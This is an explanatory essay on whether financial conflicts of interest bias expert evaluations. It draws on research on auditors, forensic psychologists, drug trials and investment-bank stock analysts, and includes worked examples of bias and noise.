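# Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Make Expert Evaluations Worse?

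## What a financial conflict of interest is and how its effect on accuracy is measured

An evaluator has a financial conflict of interest when they or their employer could gain or lose money depending on the evaluation's conclusion. These conflicts are common. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt, and drug makers pay for most trials of new medicines. Researchers have studied whether the money makes evaluations less accurate, mostly by looking at one profession at a time.

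The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as patients' health. On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects anyone's judgement. Cases where money has actually distorted a judgement are classed as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback. *Principles* concentrates on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, without claiming that money corrupts more. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adds the condition that other people must rely on the expert's judgement. A drug maker's advertisement serves the drug maker,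 but it is not a conflict of interest because nobody relies on the advertiser for an impartial verdict.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies committee expects more influence when the sum is large relative to the evaluator's usual income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the evaluator has more discretion. A technician who follows a standard procedure has little room to favour anyone, whereas the lead researcher of a trial has a great deal when deciding which patients qualify and which side effects to attribute to the drug.

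Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, here usually towards the party that pays. It differs from fraud, which requires an evaluator to report something he or she believes to be false, because a biased evaluator may believe every word of the report. It also differs from low effort. An evaluator who guesses instead of measuring will make large errors, but they favour the client only if the guesses tend to lean that way. Low effort and bias can occur together. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. It found audits selling for less than the cost of taking the readings (low effort) and reported readings clustered just under the legal limit (bias).

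Experts with a conflict often say that people should judge their work, not their finances. The National Academies committee answers that most people who depend on an evaluation cannot check it, and that those who can may only manage it after the damage has occurred. This is a good argument for having rules, but it doesn't establish how much damage there is. Researchers can estimate that by comparing hundreds of evaluations, which a reader with only one evaluation cannot do.

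### Who pays and who relies on the result

Stock analysts at banks and brokerages forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares, and investors trade on what they publish. The analyst's bank may also earn fees for selling the same company's new shares. This business can bring in more money than brokerage or research, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

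Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, for lenders and regulators. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower pays the agency. Hamilton (2011), summarising a report by the same regulator, contrasts this with a subscriber-pays model, in which the readers of the ratings pay.

Drug researchers test whether a medicine works, and regulators, doctors and patients act on the results. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, often pays for the trial. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average.

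Auditors check the company accounts that shareholders and lenders rely on. The company being audited pays the auditors, and may also buy tax advice or consulting from the same audit firm.

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test models for dangerous abilities or review safety claims. Governments, customers and the public may rely on their reports. A developer can pay for this work or supply the computing power, and even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

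### Bias, noise and accuracy

Accuracy is how close an evaluation comes to what later turns out to be true. Bias is one way to miss. The other is noise, error that scatters in both directions and averages out to zero. A standard formula combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The equation can be derived by subtracting the truth from each evaluation. The average of these differences is the bias, so each difference equals the bias plus a leftover, and the leftovers average zero. Squaring a difference gives the bias squared, the leftover squared, and twice the product of the two. The product averages zero because the leftovers do, so the average squared difference is the bias squared plus the average squared leftover, which statisticians call the variance. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the noise. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman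 About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the equation completely trivial and yet extremely important, because it puts the two kinds of error on an equal footing.

Payment can affect both bias and random error. It gives the evaluator a reason to favor the payer, which adds bias. It may also give the evaluator access to documents, data and staff that an outsider never sees, and a better-informed evaluator makes smaller random errors. Payment could therefore make evaluations more or less accurate overall.

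Suppose the client pays evaluator A, who works from the client's files. A's scores are 0.5 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so A's mean squared error is 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25. Evaluator B is independent and works from public information. B's scores have no bias but a standard deviation of 1.3, so B's mean squared error is 1.69. Assume that the noise in both evaluators' scores is normally distributed, and that anything scoring above a fixed mark passes.

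| | Mean squared error | Passes an object 0.4 below the mark | Fails an object 0.4 above the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as reported | 1.25 | 54% | 18% |
| B | 1.69 | 38% | 38% |
| A, after the reader subtracts 0.5 | 1.00 | 34% | 34% |

A is more accurate on average, and would remain so until the bias reached about 0.83. But A passes the substandard object more than half the time, while B passes it about three times in eight. Someone who wants the best single estimate of quality should hire A, but someone who mainly fears passing a bad object should hire B. Someone who mainly fears rejecting a good object has reason to prefer A. Evidence that an evaluator is less accurate therefore doesn't establish that it is more dangerous to rely on, or vice versa.

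Accuracy also depends on the number of evaluators. If their errors are independent, averaging three opinions cuts the variance to a third but does not reduce a bias they all share. The average of three evaluators like A would then have an error of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for three like B. Paid access therefore gives no advantage with three evaluators, and in larger panels evaluators like B are more accurate.

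The last row of the table shows what happens when the reader knows A's bias and subtracts it. A now beats B on the average error and on both borderline objects. This correction works only if the reader has a decent estimate of the bias and the bias is the same from case to case. A reader who subtracts 1.0 instead of 0.5 turns a generous evaluator into an equally harsh one, and the error returns to 1.25. If A is scrupulous about most objects and generous only with those just below the mark, subtracting the average bias will make the honest scores too low and leave the generous ones too high.

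Stock analysts are a real example of this exchange. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, modelled analysts who need access to company managers and can improve it by making optimistic forecasts. In the model, an optimistic forecast has the smallest expected error, and individual analysts' forecasts fitted this prediction. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, looked directly for evidence of this reward in American forecasts from 1983 to 2000. They argued that managers like forecasts that start too high, which supports the share price, and end slightly low, so that the company can beat them. Analysts whose forecasts followed that pattern had more accurate final forecasts than rivals covering the same company, and their employers were less likely to fire them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pattern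 was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points on an accuracy ranking from 0 to 100, compared with 0.4 points for the same increase in experience with the company.

Ke and Yu inferred the access rather than observed it. An analyst who worked harder during the year might also start with a forecast that was too high and end with one close to actual earnings. Two results favour the access explanation. The accuracy gain was larger for annual forecasts of companies whose earnings were hard to predict, where private information from management is most useful, and it remained after controlling for the accuracy of the analyst's first forecast. The gain also appeared at brokerages with no investment banking business, so banking fees cannot be the whole cause. The period also matters, because in October 2000 a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, barred managers from giving important private information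 to selected people.

### Three ways to measure the effect

Ideally, a researcher would watch the same evaluator judge the same object twice, once with the client's money at stake and once without. Researchers can't do that for a real evaluation, so they rely on substitutes.

One way to measure the effect on accuracy is to compare conflicted and independent evaluators of the same object. Oostrom did this with psychiatric drugs, where different funders often test the same pair against each other. Wyeth alone funded fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement.

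Comparing evaluations of the same thing deals with the most obvious selection effect, that conflicted and independent evaluators may differ because they judge different things. Oostrom shows that drug companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to test them against, so a raw comparison of industry trials with all others mixes the merits of the drugs with the influence of funding. Even with identical pairs of drugs, the comparison assumes that the trials are equivalent except for who funded them. Companies might, for example, run their trials early, when a new drug has happened to do unusually well, and leave the disappointing later years to others. Oostrom found similar results after allowing for the time since approval, and again with only the trials conducted after approval.

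Even a well-controlled comparison of paid and independent evaluators' scores for the same object shows only that the scores differ, not which evaluator is wrong. If the paid evaluator's score is half a point higher, the paid evaluator may be too generous or the independent one too harsh.

Measuring accuracy requires the truth or something close to it, so some researchers compare judgements with later outcomes. This can reveal bias and noise separately, as Li (2013) showed in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Some of the scientists on the review panels worked in the applicant's own area. If they favoured that area regardless of merit, their presence should have helped strong and weak applicants in it equally, whereas if they only understood it better, their presence should have helped strong applicants and hurt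 weak ones. Li measured merit by citations to the work each application proposed, including work that rejected applicants went on to publish anyway. Because good scientists are also more likely to have connections on a panel, Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence.

Reviewers favoured their own area but were also better at telling good work from bad within it, and Li estimated that treating connected applicants as strangers would lower the quality of funded research by two to three percent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), reports a little more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. These reviewers had a professional stake but no client, so the study shows that closeness can bring both knowledge and partiality,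 but not which has the larger effect when the evaluator is also paid.

Selection can badly distort an outcome check, because evaluators often choose what to evaluate. *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), a Stanford Graduate School of Business press release on research by Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien covering 523 analysts and 3,774 companies, reports that analysts start covering a share when their information is favourable and drop it when the news turns bad. If evaluator B judges a set of objects that all sit exactly at the pass mark and publishes only the favourable scores, the published errors will average about +1.04, twice evaluator A's bias, even though no payment is involved.

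Banks can also appear biased when they are not. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) point out in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* that a bank may finance a company because it already thinks well of it. An affiliated analyst, one whose employer does or seeks such business with the company, may therefore be sincerely too optimistic. To test for this, they compare the same analyst's earnings forecast and recommendation for the same share, since a sincere optimist should be optimistic in both. Selection can also affect which analysts are studied. Ke and Yu warn that studies requiring several years of data on each analyst lose many of the less biased ones, who are more likely to have left.

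The outcome used to judge a forecast can also be unreliable. Companies have some freedom in the earnings they report, and Louis, Sun and Urcan (2012), in *Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?*, found that analysts apparently departed from management's guidance to correct for this. Their forecasts were then further from reported earnings but gave investors more information about the company. Judging these forecasts only against reported earnings would have made them look worse. Other outcomes become known only years later, or never, as when a product is never exposed to the conditions under which it would fail.

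Random assignment removes the selection problem. If chance decides which objects fall under which payment arrangement, the groups differ only by luck, so a difference in the reports too large to be luck must come from the arrangement. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned factories in Gujarat to existing or new audit rules and tested the auditors' reports with back-checks, which were independent measurements of the same pollution. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, so differences between auditors could not explain the result. Such an experiment shows that the arrangement as a whole changed the reports in that place. It isolates the effect of who pays the auditor only if nothing else changes, and in Gujarat the new rules also ended the factories' choice of auditor, raised auditors' pay and added the back-checks.

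## How payment shifts a judgement that the evaluator believes is honest

An evaluator can reach a verdict that suits the client in two ways. One is deliberate shading, where the evaluator knows the honest answer but reports a more favourable one because the client will reward it. The other is motivated reasoning, where the evaluator wants one answer to be true and tests the evidence for it less rigorously than the evidence against it. An evaluator who has reasoned this way will sincerely say that the fee made no difference.

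Motivated reasoning can bias a report without any false statement. Suppose an inspector measures a product that sits exactly at the pass mark, using an instrument that errs high as often as low. The inspector reports the first reading if it is a pass, but otherwise suspects the instrument, measures again and reports the second reading. Every number in the report is a real reading, and measuring twice feels like diligence, but the product now passes 75% of the time instead of 50%. This habit matters most when the product's quality is ambiguous. If the product is clearly bad, with a true quality two standard deviations of measurement error below the mark, its chance of passing rises only from 2.3% to 4.5%.

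One way to tell deliberate shading from motivated reasoning is to pay the evaluator to be accurate and keep the answer from the client. An evaluator who was shading should then give the figure they believe. One who was reasoning towards a wanted answer already believes the biased figure, so the bias should remain. Timing also helps, because a person can shade a report whenever the offer of money arrives, but motivated reasoning has to happen while they are weighing the evidence. Checking whether the bias is larger when the evidence is ambiguous is a poorer test, since someone who shades deliberately also prefers cases in which nobody can prove the exaggeration.

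### Paying people to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran the accuracy test on 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers in Pittsburgh. Each group of four consisted of the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about the company, an online service for settling disputes. The buyer and seller each announced a valuation, and each agent publicly endorsed the client's figure or suggested another. Each agent then gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. The instructions asked agents to make this valuation as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

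Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of individual valuations, a ratio called Cohen's d, and psychologists conventionally call a d above 0.8 large. The professors' figure lies almost midway between the two averages, so each side leaned roughly $4 million towards its client. Valuations also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of $7.4 million for sellers' agents and $5.1 million for buyers' agents. Measured by mean squared error, this noise made up about four-fifths of the sellers' agents' error and three-fifths of the buyers' agents', and bias made up the rest.

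The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, when these were actually $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Agents could also bet on their own accuracy. Anyone deliberately shading a valuation would have known when to bet, but agents who were close to the professors' figure were no more likely to bet than those who were far from it.

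The amount of money at stake had less effect than Moore and colleagues expected. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a payment that rose with the client's success in the negotiation, or $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards, as a stand-in for future business. The agents' private valuations favoured the client under all three schemes, with no significant difference between them. This is only weak evidence that the size of the incentive doesn't matter, because the experiment had just 56 agents in six groups. The results for the flat-fee agents are more informative, because these agents favoured the client even though they gained nothing by it and could earn $3 by being accurate. This suggests that even a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict can bias an evaluator by putting him or her on somebody's side.

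A further experiment with 112 new participants fixed every agent's fee at $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million (Cohen's d of about 1.0). Valuations by agents who never met their clients favored those clients by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

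Both experiments have a weakness that their designers acknowledge. The agents had already taken a public position, and they may have repeated it in private to avoid looking inconsistent. A $3 bonus may have been too small to outweigh that concern. The agents were also advocates with a duty to help one side, whereas a credit rating agency or a drug researcher is supposed to be neutral from the start.

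Moore and colleagues came closer to a neutral evaluation in a study of 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others (d of about 0.37). Their own valuations also favoured the company more, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not significant. The test statistic they give implies that it was significant, though the averages and standard deviations fit better with their conclusion that it was not. The auditors' years of experience made no difference.

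The experiment may understate the usual effect, because these auditors had reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment also can't separate deliberate shading from motivated reasoning, because nobody paid the auditors for accuracy. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that unnoticed bias explains real audit failures, but this remains in dispute.

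### Learning about the money before or after the evidence

The timing test avoids some of these problems because it holds the payment constant and changes only when people learn about it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same case papers, based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and their pay depended on the settlement they negotiated. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if the guess was close.

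When students learned their roles before reading the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6% failed to settle. Students in both conditions had the same money at stake and the same reason to guess accurately, so most of the gap seems to have arisen during the reading, as motivated reasoning predicts. The remaining $7,000 could come from how students remembered the papers once they had a side, or from ordinary optimism about their chances.

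In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues studied paid advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned of the commission before comparing the investments, and others only after forming an opinion. Those who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that carried the commission. The commission was the same for both groups, so the timing would not have mattered if advisers had simply recommended whichever investment paid them.

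This result may mean that many people follow an incentive only while they can think of themselves as honest. An adviser who has already decided that one investment is better must knowingly overrule that opinion to earn a commission on the other. If the adviser hears about the commission first, they can give more weight to whatever favours the paying investment and never have to choose between the commission and their own opinion. Most paid evaluators know who the client is before they begin work, so their judgement can be biased in this second way.

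### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to assess the same offender. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier comparison of real cases in which the state's experts scored the same offenders as more psychopathic than the defence's experts did (d > 0.83). Payment need not be the cause, because lawyers can choose experts who already share their views, and experts also choose their clients. In a survey of 206 forensic psychologists reported in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016), those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

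In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues report an experiment that removed this selection effect by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training in two risk scales and returned three weeks later to score case files, at $100 each, for what they believed was a large legal case. A retired lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes. He told half, chosen at random, that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. They all scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

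One of the scales was the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist with a maximum score of 40, on which courts often treat 30 as the threshold for dangerousness. On each of the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size was d = 0.85. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

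That comparison overstates the effect of allegiance. The 3% figure assumes that experts score as consistently as the checklist's published precision implies, but these experts were less consistent. A three-point gap and a d of 0.85 imply a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Two unbiased experts whose scores varied that much would differ by more than six points in the prosecution's favour about 11% of the time, so allegiance made gaps that large roughly two and a half times as common.

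The experiment shows that believing they worked for a particular client changed the experts' scores, because the two groups were randomly assigned and paid the same. It doesn't show which group was nearer the truth. It also doesn't rule out deliberate shading, because nobody rewarded the experts for accuracy and some may have knowingly given the lawyer the scores he wanted. The follow-up surveys favour motivated reasoning only weakly, because experts who shaded their scores would also deny it. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that the experts recognised allegiance as a general problem but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Experts in public service thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older and younger experts blamed each other.

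The bias could be larger or smaller in real cases than in this experiment. An expert who works with a lawyer for months and hopes for more business has stronger reasons to please than one who hears a 15-minute talk. But a real expert may face cross-examination, which Murrie's participants did not. The experiment will be hard to repeat. Boccaccini said forensic experts would never believe the team again, even in a study without deception.

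### Ambiguity and structured scales

The experts' other scale was the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending mainly from facts such as age and past convictions. The PCL-R requires more interpretation, for example about whether an offender feels remorse. Allegiance had less effect on the Static-99R. Pacific Standard reports that a six-point gap appeared in 29% of pairs on the PCL-R, while a gap equally large relative to the scale's normal measurement error appeared in 18 to 20% of pairs on the Static-99R. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the difference to the PCL-R's reliance on clinical inference. The comparison is good because the same people scored the same files, but the scales also measure different things, so clinical inference may not be the whole explanation.

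The evidence from less structured tasks is mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous child abuse case and asked them to rate the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. Each participant received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. The average rating was 27 among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 20 among those working for the defence. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the test across all three groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). With fewer than the planned 206 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

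A clearer difference appeared in the evidence that participants called most important. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's selection from −1, if all of it favoured the defence, to +1, if all of it favoured the victim's lawyer. Experts engaged by the defence scored 0.19 lower than those engaged by the victim's lawyer, which was just statistically significant. But each sender also argued their case in the letter, so participants may have been responding to the arguments more than to the client. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance with letters from the two sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not with the same materials.

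Otzipka and Volbert also tried to reduce the bias by teaching half the participants to list the evidence in a grid, mark whether each item fitted each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The grid had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. Of the 31 defence experts who used it, 26 selected only evidence that undermined the allegation. Unlike the Static-99R, which fixes its items in advance, the grid let each expert choose which evidence to include.

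Even with fixed items, evaluators have some choice in how they report a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey in which evaluators explained how they report Static-99R scores. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred to quote five-year reoffending rates and mention the uncertainty. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk offenders. The survey can't separate the influence of clients from the kind of selection that Neal found, but it shows how two experts could agree on an offender's score and still give a court very different impressions of the danger.

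## Favouring a client's shares: stock analysts at investment banks

Stock analysts' work is easier to check than forensic experts' work, because companies report their earnings within months of a forecast and share prices show what an investor would have gained by following the advice.

Analysts at banks and brokerages traditionally gave their research away. Fund managers who liked it traded through the analyst's firm, which earned commissions. The firm's investment bankers also earned fees from the companies the analyst covered. Both kinds of income give analysts a reason to be optimistic. Buy recommendations tend to produce more trading than sell recommendations, and a company planning to sell new shares is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst is telling investors to avoid them.

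Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe how banking fees affected analysts' pay. Analysts who helped win share offerings could earn bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts'. Pay also depended on reputation, especially on an annual magazine poll of more than 750 money managers. Only two of the poll's four criteria, stock picking and earnings estimates, directly concerned accuracy. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* published a Morgan Stanley memo proposing a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

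### Recommendations after a share offering

The two main kinds of judgement analysts publish are earnings forecasts and recommendations to buy, hold or sell. A forecast is a number that can soon be checked against the earnings the company reports. A recommendation usually has no deadline or specified return, so an analyst whose "buy" has lost money can always say that it needs more time.

Michaely and Womack studied recommendations for 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 or 1991. The bank that arranges such a sale is called the lead underwriter. In the year after each offering, lead underwriters' analysts issued 112 new "buy" recommendations for their own clients, and analysts at other firms issued 102. The table gives average returns relative to companies of similar size.

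| | Lead underwriter's "buys" | Other firms' "buys" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the underwriters' picks had done 18.4 percentage points worse than other analysts' picks. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack allowed for industry, company size and the timing of the recommendation. New shares are volatile and the groups were small, so the 18.4-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 34 points based on its standard error. Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend a client's shares after a fall, when the client most needed the help, while other analysts recommended shares that were rising.

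To test whether underwriters simply employ worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 large banks, the recommended shares of other banks' clients did better. If there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

Michaely and Womack acknowledge two other explanations. The company may have chosen a bank whose analyst already thought highly of it, or an analyst who worked on the offering may have become attached to the company and overlooked bad news, a form of motivated reasoning. The investor loses money either way, but the remedies differ. Taking banking fees out of analysts' bonuses would remove a reason to deliberately inflate recommendations, but it wouldn't stop companies from choosing banks whose analysts already favour them.

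O'Brien, McNichols and Lin tried to separate these explanations in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships* (2005) by measuring how quickly analysts changed their recommendations. Affiliated analysts were slower than unaffiliated ones to downgrade a share and quicker to upgrade one from "hold". If companies had merely chosen banks whose analysts already favoured them, affiliated analysts would have started out more favourable but should have responded to bad news as fast as anyone else. This is good evidence that the companies' choice of bank doesn't fully explain the difference, although an analyst who had become sincerely attached to a client would behave the same way as one protecting a fee.

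### Forecasts by the same banks

If affiliated analysts were simply too hopeful about their clients, their earnings forecasts should have been too high as well. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared forecasts and recommendations for established American companies that sold additional shares between 1989 and 1994. They paired each lead underwriter's forecast or recommendation before the offering with one for the same company by an analyst whose bank had no underwriting tie to it. Except for long-term growth forecasts, both items in a pair had to be issued within 60 days of each other.

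| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings this year, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Forecast earnings next year, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Forecast annual earnings growth over five years | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| "Strong buy" or "buy" | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| "Hold" | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| "Sell" or "strong sell" | 0.7% | 5.8% |

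The near-term forecasts were almost identical, but the recommendations were very different. Growth forecasts, which take five years to check, differed slightly in the expected direction. One explanation Lin and McNichols offer is that investors can detect an inflated earnings forecast within a year, whereas an inflated recommendation is hard to prove. The pattern also fits the sign of strategic behaviour that Malmendier and Shanthikumar proposed. They found that small traders followed recommendations but not forecasts, which could give analysts a further reason to inflate only their recommendations.

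Selection could still explain part of the difference, because analysts can agree about next year's earnings and disagree about the distant future. Lin and McNichols found that lead underwriters' analysts were already more favourable three years before an offering, by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and that the gap grew to 0.5 points in the six months before it. The early gap suggests that some of the optimism preceded the deal. The growth could reflect selection or flattery, because the months before an offering are when a company chooses its bank and when flattery is most useful. But even the early optimism may not have been sincere, because lead underwriters kept that role in about 65% of a company's later offerings, so many of these analysts may already have had a client to protect.

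### Whether investors lost money

Favourable recommendations hurt investors only if the shares then do badly. Lin and McNichols found no significant difference between the returns on affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' recommendations after the market's first reaction. They suggest that affiliated analysts may have had better information, which offset their bias. Their result may also differ from Michaely and Womack's because Lin and McNichols studied established companies, about which outsiders know more, and stopped measuring returns when an analyst changed a recommendation or dropped the company. Michaely and Womack measured returns over a full year.

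*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) also found bias but no obvious loss to investors. Recommendations were more favourable where the conflict of interest was larger, but returns over the next year were unrelated to its size. The study's measure of conflict included potential clients as well as existing ones, and fees from merger advice as well as share offerings.

*Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covers recommendations from 1996 to mid-2003. Shares that independent firms rated "buy" beat the banks' "buys" by almost 8 percentage points a year, but the banks' "holds" and "sells" were better advice by about 4.5 points a year. The banks' "buys" lagged mainly after technology shares peaked in March 2000, when the banks' analysts seem to have been reluctant to downgrade companies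 whose prospects had worsened.

Both results can arise without any difference in skill if the banks set a lower bar for a "buy". Suppose two analysts rank the same companies equally well, but one rates the top 61.3% as "buys" and the other the top 79.8%, the proportions that Lin and McNichols found. If the companies' prospects are normally distributed, the stricter analyst's "buys" average 0.62 standard deviations above the mean and the generous analyst's only 0.35. But a "hold" from the generous analyst is a stronger warning, because the companies that analyst doesn't recommend average 1.39 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.99 for the stricter analyst.

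Analysts without banking colleagues sometimes made worse forecasts. Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008), in *Do non-investment bank analysts make better earnings forecasts?*, found that analysts at brokerages were less accurate and more optimistic than those at investment banks, and that the banks' better staff explained only part of the difference. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found more optimism at firms that funded research through trading alone than at firms that also had underwriting income. Brokerage analysts may have no banking clients to please, but they still need investors to trade. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, cite both studies as evidence that trading commissions create a conflict of their own.

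The evidence of harm is strongest for banks' "buy" recommendations on their own clients, particularly newly listed companies and companies whose prospects were deteriorating. It doesn't show that bank analysts were less accurate in general. Small investors who bought whatever the underwriter recommended could have lost heavily, though a fund manager could have done well by using the bank's earnings forecasts and treating its "buy" recommendations sceptically.

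### Careers that rewarded optimism

Analysts were rewarded for optimism with better jobs as well as banking bonuses. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than their rivals' were also more likely to make such a move. When analysts covered companies that their own firms had underwritten, their job prospects depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same shift occurred across the industry during the share boom of the late 1990s.

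Job records can't show why an employer preferred optimistic analysts. It may have hired them because they were also better at winning over fund managers or company executives. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who covered banks, and who might therefore later work for a company they evaluated. Their forecasts for banks that might hire them started the year relatively high and ended it relatively low, the same pattern that Ke and Yu had linked to access. Their forecasts for banks that were unlikely to hire them did not follow this pattern. Analysts with a larger bias were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

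This finding makes the contrast between forecasts and recommendations less clear. Even when a forecast will soon be compared with the company's results, analysts can bias it by being optimistic early in the year and correcting the figure later. A researcher who measured only the last forecast would miss the early optimism.

### The Global Settlement

In 2001, after the collapse of internet shares, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the bank Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget. The investigation led to the Global Research Analyst Settlement of 2003. Twelve banks eventually joined it and paid more than $1.4 billion, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014). They had to separate research from investment banking and have a chaperone present whenever the two departments communicated. At about the same time, the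 industry's self-regulators introduced new conflict-of-interest rules for all banks.

Analysts' recommendations changed quickly. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that favourable recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. A higher bar for "buy" would produce this pattern. Many firms also replaced five-level rating scales with three-level ones, which removed some detail. Kadan and colleagues concluded that recommendations as a whole became less informative, so reducing bias did not automatically give investors better information.

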